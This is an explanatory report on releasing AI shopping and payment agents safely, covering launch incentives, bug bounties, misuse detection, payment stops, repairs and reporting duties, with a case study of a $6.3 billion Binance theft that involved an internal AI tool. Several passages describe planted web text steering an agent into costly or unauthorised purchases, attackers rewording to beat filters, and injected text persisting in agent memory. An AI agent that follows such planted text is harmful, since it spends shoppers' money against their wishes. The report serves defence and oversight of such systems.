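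This affects how carefully firms launch. Suppose a month of further testing would halve an expected loss of $200,000 and cost the maker $60,000 in delayed revenue. The delay is worthwhile overall because it prevents $100,000 in expected losses. But a maker that bears only 20% of the loss would save $20,000 by waiting, so it would launch now. With these numbers, the maker has a financial reason to wait only if it bears more than 60% of the loss.

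Other pressures make up part of the difference. Shops that lose money can refuse agents, and a network can withdraw a maker's registration. American Express says it will cover errors by the agent, according to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*. A company that pays for these errors has a much stronger reason to find out how often agents go wrong before it admits more of them. A maker could do the same by promising refunds during the early stages, when the caps keep the cost small.

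Based on the table, credit cards are the better choice for shoppers. ConsumerAffairs notes that the Federal Trade Commission recommends them for online purchases. ConsumerAffairs also advises people to keep the instructions they gave the agent.

### The case for launching sooner

Real use exposes faults that preparation misses. Riskified discovered that Instant Checkout was missing fraud data because it could test a live service, and OpenAI could not have learned in a laboratory how few Walmart shoppers would complete a purchase inside ChatGPT. A company that waits until its agent is perfect before releasing it will get this kind of information later.

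Delay harms the people who would have benefited, such as a shopper who can't easily use a website herself. The overall harm is probably small for now. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that only 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay, and the Uber figures suggest that far fewer have done so.

Careful firms also worry about losing customers to less careful ones. *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) reports that financial technology companies were already moving ahead while banks were asking for standards. In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, one commentator warns that ChatGPT "will eat their lunch" if banks don't bring language models into their own services. The argument that slower firms will lose customers can justify almost any launch, and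 people with something to sell often make it.

A stronger form of this argument is that people who can't get a safer service may use an agent that asks for their card details and types them into websites. The Standard's *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* includes such agents among the dangers banks listed. A wallet that pays with single-purchase tokens would be a clear improvement for these people.

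Whether an earlier launch reduces harm depends on who joins. Suppose users lose an average of $20 a year with the risky alternative and $5 with the new agent. Everyone who switches saves $15, while everyone who would otherwise have shopped for themselves loses $5 (ignoring, for simplicity, what they already lose to fraud). The launch reduces total losses only if more than one user in four is switching from the riskier service. The argument is therefore a good reason to open the invited stage early to people who already use agents to shop, but a much weaker reason to rush the release to everyone. A maker can check how many users are switching by asking each tester how they bought things before.

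## Detecting, stopping and repairing after release

A stop condition protects customers only if the maker notices when it is met and can halt the payments. This work has six steps after launch, and each needs information that the maker has to start collecting before launch.

| Step | What the maker needs | How the step commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | A contact that somebody reads, and enough detail to repeat the problem | The finder expects punishment, or nobody can reproduce the report |
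| Detect misuse | Records of what the agent read, requested and bought | The attack looks like ordinary use |
| Stop it | A list of every permission that can still move money | Closing one route leaves another open |
| Repair | The input that caused the failure and the exact version it affected | The repair covers one wording of an attack |
| Get the repair installed | A count of users on each version | Users don't update |
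| Tell those affected | A list of the accounts the attack reached | The first explanation turns out to be wrong |

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, went through most of these steps after thieves took about $6.3 billion from it on 29 October 2026. The thieves got in through employees' computers, not a flaw in a newly released product, but their route included an AI tool. Binance and outside analysts have published enough dates to show where detection and stopping failed.

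### Reports from outsiders and staff

After release, a maker can open its bug bounty to anyone. The rules should state which systems people may attack, how quickly the maker will answer and what it pays. They should also include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Without it, someone who finds a way to read other customers' card labels may not report it.

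The rules for a payment agent also need to specify whether misleading the model counts as a vulnerability. A researcher who gets the agent to buy the $260 trainers hasn't found a faulty line of code, so a reviewer used to ordinary bugs might close the report. The reviewer might also fail to reproduce the attack. If a planted text works one time in ten, a single replay will fail 90% of the time, and it takes 22 replays to have a 90% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. A useful report therefore includes the full text of the page, the shopper's request, the time and the agent's version.

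Public bounties also attract wrong reports, and AI models have made plausible ones easy to write. If 200 reports arrive in a month, each takes half an hour to check and 5% are correct, the maker spends 100 hours to confirm ten flaws. The maker can cut this time by asking reporters to demonstrate the flaw with a wrong order placed from a test account, because ordinary code can compare the order with the request.

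Staff also need a safe way to report incidents. The second Binance engineer whose computer the thieves infected was interviewing for another job at the time. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, Ori Segal, head of the security firm Cybore, points out that an employee may delay reporting such an incident because it means admitting to a job search on a work computer. He advises companies to promise in advance not to punish people for these reports.

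### Detecting misuse

The attackers behind the BRICKSTORM intrusions stayed hidden for an average of 393 days. At Binance, the thieves infected the second engineer's computer in September, so they had between four and eight weeks inside the company. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* quotes Binance as saying that the security software on its employees' computers didn't detect the malware.

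According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), Binance detected and prevented 57 other suspected North Korean attacks during 2026. It stopped 57 of 58, or over 98%, but the one that succeeded cost $6.3 billion.

The maker of a shopping agent needs a record that links the shopper's request, the text the agent read, each tool call and the final order. The record has to include a copy of the text itself, because a dishonest shop can change its page later. Ordinary code should write the record, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

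Even with good records, most alarms will be false. Suppose the agent's 100,000 customers place about 6,700 orders a day, and attacks cause one order in 1,000. A detector that catches 80% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest orders will raise about 72 alarms a day, and staff who check them all will find about five real attacks.

Grouping the orders by shop works better. Suppose 20% of honest shoppers choose something more expensive than the cheapest match for their request. A shop with 50 orders should have about ten such orders, and would have 20 or more by chance only about one time in a thousand. If 30 of its 50 buyers got a more expensive product, somebody should read the text that the shop's page showed their agents. No shopper could notice this pattern from their own order. An attacker can weaken this method by spreading the orders over many shop names, so the maker should also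 group them by the account that receives the money.

### From a tampered download to the signing system

Binance published its own account of the theft on 3 November. In June, an engineer on its wallet systems who wanted an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials. But the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were, and Binance couldn't take that information back.

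In September, people posing as company executives interviewed another engineer for a job and gave him a coding assignment that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers. One belonged to the engineer from June, according to Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026). On one of the computers, the attackers found permission to deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers.

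Nine days later, they used the June engineer's stolen credentials on the other engineer's computer to deploy a container, and a script in it started the theft. Those nine days were probably the best chance to prevent the theft, since the attackers controlled the computers they needed but had not yet taken any money.

An exchange keeps some of its customers' money in hot wallets, which stay online so that withdrawals are quick. A signing system checks each withdrawal against the company's rules and then approves it with the wallet's secret key. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* reports that TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, concluded that Binance's signing system had signed the thieves' withdrawals. Binance found no evidence that any key had leaked. Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi explains in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto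 attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that once attackers control software with permission to sign, "it doesn't really matter if the key itself is secure".

### What the AI tool did

The attackers used the AI tool to move from one engineer's computer to two others, which Segal calls the new element. By his account, the rest of the route needed no language model: the tampered installer, the sham interview and its infected assignment, the stolen logins, and an overly broad permission to deploy software. The attackers used the AI coding tool that the first engineer wanted in June only as bait.

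It isn't clear how the attackers misused the internal tool. Binance refers to "compromised internal AI tooling", while ITPro describes a flaw in the tool. The attackers may have planted text that misled a model, or they may have sent the tool commands from an infected computer that it trusted. The case is therefore no evidence of how common prompt injection is. It is better evidence for least privilege, because a tool that let one engineer's computer take over two others had too much access, however the attackers misused it.

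The National's article, published the day after the theft, also quotes Magalhaes as saying he saw no sign that AI was used. Binance's report, published four days later, supersedes his statement on the internal tool, but it doesn't show that the attackers used their own AI.

### Why the transfers went on

The thieves took most of the money in about 20 minutes, starting at 20:05 UTC. Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals as a precaution, but a suspension only stops the exchange from processing its customers' requests. The thieves had obtained a signature from one of Binance's Ethereum wallets that gave their program permission to empty the wallet. The signature named no amount or recipient, and the permission had no expiry date. In AP2's terms, it resembled an open mandate with no limits.

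The program needed no further approval from Binance, so the thieves could take any new money that reached the wallet. Binance could not refuse incoming transfers on the blockchain. Crypto Valley Journal lists further sweeps at 20:41, 21:04, 22:39 and 23:56. The sweeps ended after Binance cancelled the permission at 00:10, almost four hours after the first one.

Another wave of transfers hit the Avalanche and Polygon blockchains at about 23:05. TRM found no standing permission on these networks, only ordinary signed transfers. Either the thieves could still use the signing system three hours into the attack, or they were submitting signatures they had collected earlier. In the second case, shutting down the signing system at 22:00 would not have stopped these transfers either.

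### What a working stop needs

The maker needs a complete list of the permissions it has granted so that it can revoke every one. TRM recommends a revocation process that the company has tested and approved in advance, so that nobody has to design it or seek approval during an attack. Similarly, if the maker of a shopping agent closes the chat window while open mandates and payment tokens remain valid, whoever controls the agent's signing key can still finish purchases. The instruction to stop has to reach the credential provider, which can refuse the payments.

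Rate limits reduce what a thief can take before anyone reacts, but they are valuable mainly when a quick stop follows. The Block's *Binance*, a review favourable to the exchange, reports that Binance's customers withdrew $4.65 billion in the first 9.5 hours after it reopened withdrawals. That is about $8 million a minute at an unusually busy time, whereas the thieves took roughly $300 million a minute. A limit at twice the customers' rate would have held the first 20 minutes' loss to about $330 million. But over the four hours that Binance took to cancel the permission, the same limit would have let through about $4 billion.

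The limit also has to work outside the system that the attacker controls. A rule inside the signing system would probably have failed along with that system. Binance's most robust limit was the amount it kept online, and the theft came to about 4.4% of its reserves. A $20 wallet limits a shopping agent's losses in the same way.

Separate approval means that a second person or system, on different equipment, must agree before a large or unusual payment goes out. Binance had an approval process but said the standing permission had not gone through it. TRM therefore recommends separate signing systems and approval paths for each blockchain and type of wallet, so that control of one doesn't give control of all. Approval can also fail because the approver doesn't understand the request. Bruikman (2026), in *Clear Signing*, says this "blind signing" contributed to billions in losses, including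 the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The standard she announces is meant to make wallets show what a transaction will do in terms the wallet's owner can understand.

Someone also needs the authority to stop payments on suspicion alone. Legal 500's *The $6.3 Billion Binance Hack* (2026) advises companies to plan to contain an attack before they know all the facts, and to decide in advance who may halt transactions. A rough calculation supports this. The shopping-agent attack estimated earlier cost $200,000 in two days, or about $4,200 an hour. If the maker earns $1 on each order, a one-hour pause costs it about $280, so pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds about 7%. Pausing only the suspect shop costs much less, so the maker could do that on weaker evidence.

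### Repairing an agent

Correcting the length check behind MongoBleed stopped the attack on every patched MongoDB server, but updating an agent's model or filter only makes an attack less likely to succeed.

Suppose an attack reaches 1,000 users a day, works on half of them and takes $200 from each, so users lose $100,000 a day. The maker can update the filter so that the attack works only 5% of the time, lower the cap on payments to new payees to $20, or both. After a week, the attacker finds new wording that restores the 50% success rate.

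| Repair | Daily loss at first | Daily loss after the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|
| New filter | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| $20 cap | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Both | $1,000 | $10,000 |

The filter and the cap look equally good on the first day, but only the cap still works a week later. The filter is worth having anyway, because it makes the attacker do more work and reduces losses until the attacker adapts. But the maker shouldn't raise the cap again just because the new filter has passed its tests.

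Changing the access means removing whatever the attack used. If planted text led the agent to look up another customer's card, the maker should take away the agent's ability to choose whose account to open, as A-VIP does. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports, for example, that Binance rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls and retired the affected engineers' credentials and tokens.

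Planted text can also survive the repair. An agent may have copied it into its memory, its notes or an instruction file such as the one in the Downloads folder, and a new model will read it there. The maker should search those places and delete the text, along with anything the agent wrote after reading it. If the maker can't tell which entries are affected, it may have to restore a copy of the memory from before the attack, and customers will lose some of their saved preferences.

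A maker who rushes out a newer model to stop one attack could make another more effective. In Google's sample shopping agent, the Gemini model that replaced the default was three times as easy to steer with a false claim as the old one. The maker should therefore repeat the full set of attack tests on the new version. Going back to the old model if something breaks also brings back the old weakness, which is another reason to tighten the limits first.

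### Getting the repair installed

A maker that runs the agent on its own servers can update everyone at once, as MongoDB did for its Atlas customers. Updating software on users' machines takes much longer. If half of the users who haven't yet updated do so every 14 days, in line with the median for Windows workstations, it takes 93 days to reach 99% of users. With automatic updates that reach half of the remaining users each day, it takes less than a week.

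An agent's maker may be able to force users to update, which MongoDB could not do. MongoDB's database runs without contacting the company, but most installed agents have to call a model on somebody's server. If the maker runs that server, it can refuse requests from versions with a known flaw until users update. Some users will lose the service in the middle of a task, so the maker should reserve this for serious flaws and give warning when it can. It won't work for agents like OpenClaw, whose owners can connect them to another company's model.

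The maker also needs to count how many installations remain on each version. Patch downloads don't measure this, because one person may download the patch several times while another never hears of it. Add-ons and tools from other companies need their own count, since an up-to-date agent can still load an old, vulnerable connector.

### Telling customers, partners and authorities

The people who can still recover the money need to hear first. Much of what the thieves took from Binance was in stablecoins, digital currencies that track the dollar and that their issuers can freeze. The issuers Tether and Circle froze the first addresses about an hour after the theft began. By then, the thieves had converted about $786 million into currencies that no issuer can freeze. They lost 12% to 26% of the market price on some of these trades, evidently because they valued speed more.

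Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that the issuers and other partners froze nearly $3 billion within the first day. Two days after the theft, the FBI published 628 addresses linked to the thieves and asked other companies to block them.

Customers need to know whether they have lost money, who will cover it and what they should do. Binance said on the first day that it would cover all losses, which answered the most urgent question. It took longer to explain the cause, first naming a possibly compromised laptop, then reporting further points of entry a day later and publishing a fuller account on 3 November. Bulusu (2026), in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*, reports that it then hired three outside firms to review its security. A company can't wait weeks to say anything, but it should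 make clear when its explanation is still unconfirmed.

Scammers contact worried customers after a theft, so a maker should send its notices inside its own app and tell people to ignore links from elsewhere. With a shopping agent, many victims won't know anything happened, so the maker has to search its records for everyone who bought from the dishonest shop and write to them.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users.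 The Act set 11 September 2026 as the start of the reporting duty and 11 December 2027 as the start of most of its other requirements.

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. That could plausibly include an agent's susceptibility to planted text that makes it pay the wrong shop. But makers have to report a flaw only when there is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it, so a maker that keeps no record of what its agent read would seldom have anything to report. The reporting duty by itself therefore gives makers little reason to look harder for such evidence.

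While the Act was being drafted, security researchers objected that governments would collect reports of unpatched flaws, which could leak or be used by intelligence agencies. The concern is reasonable, since WannaCry relied on a leaked exploit. The final text lets the national team delay passing on a report in exceptional cases and requires little technical detail in the 24-hour warning.
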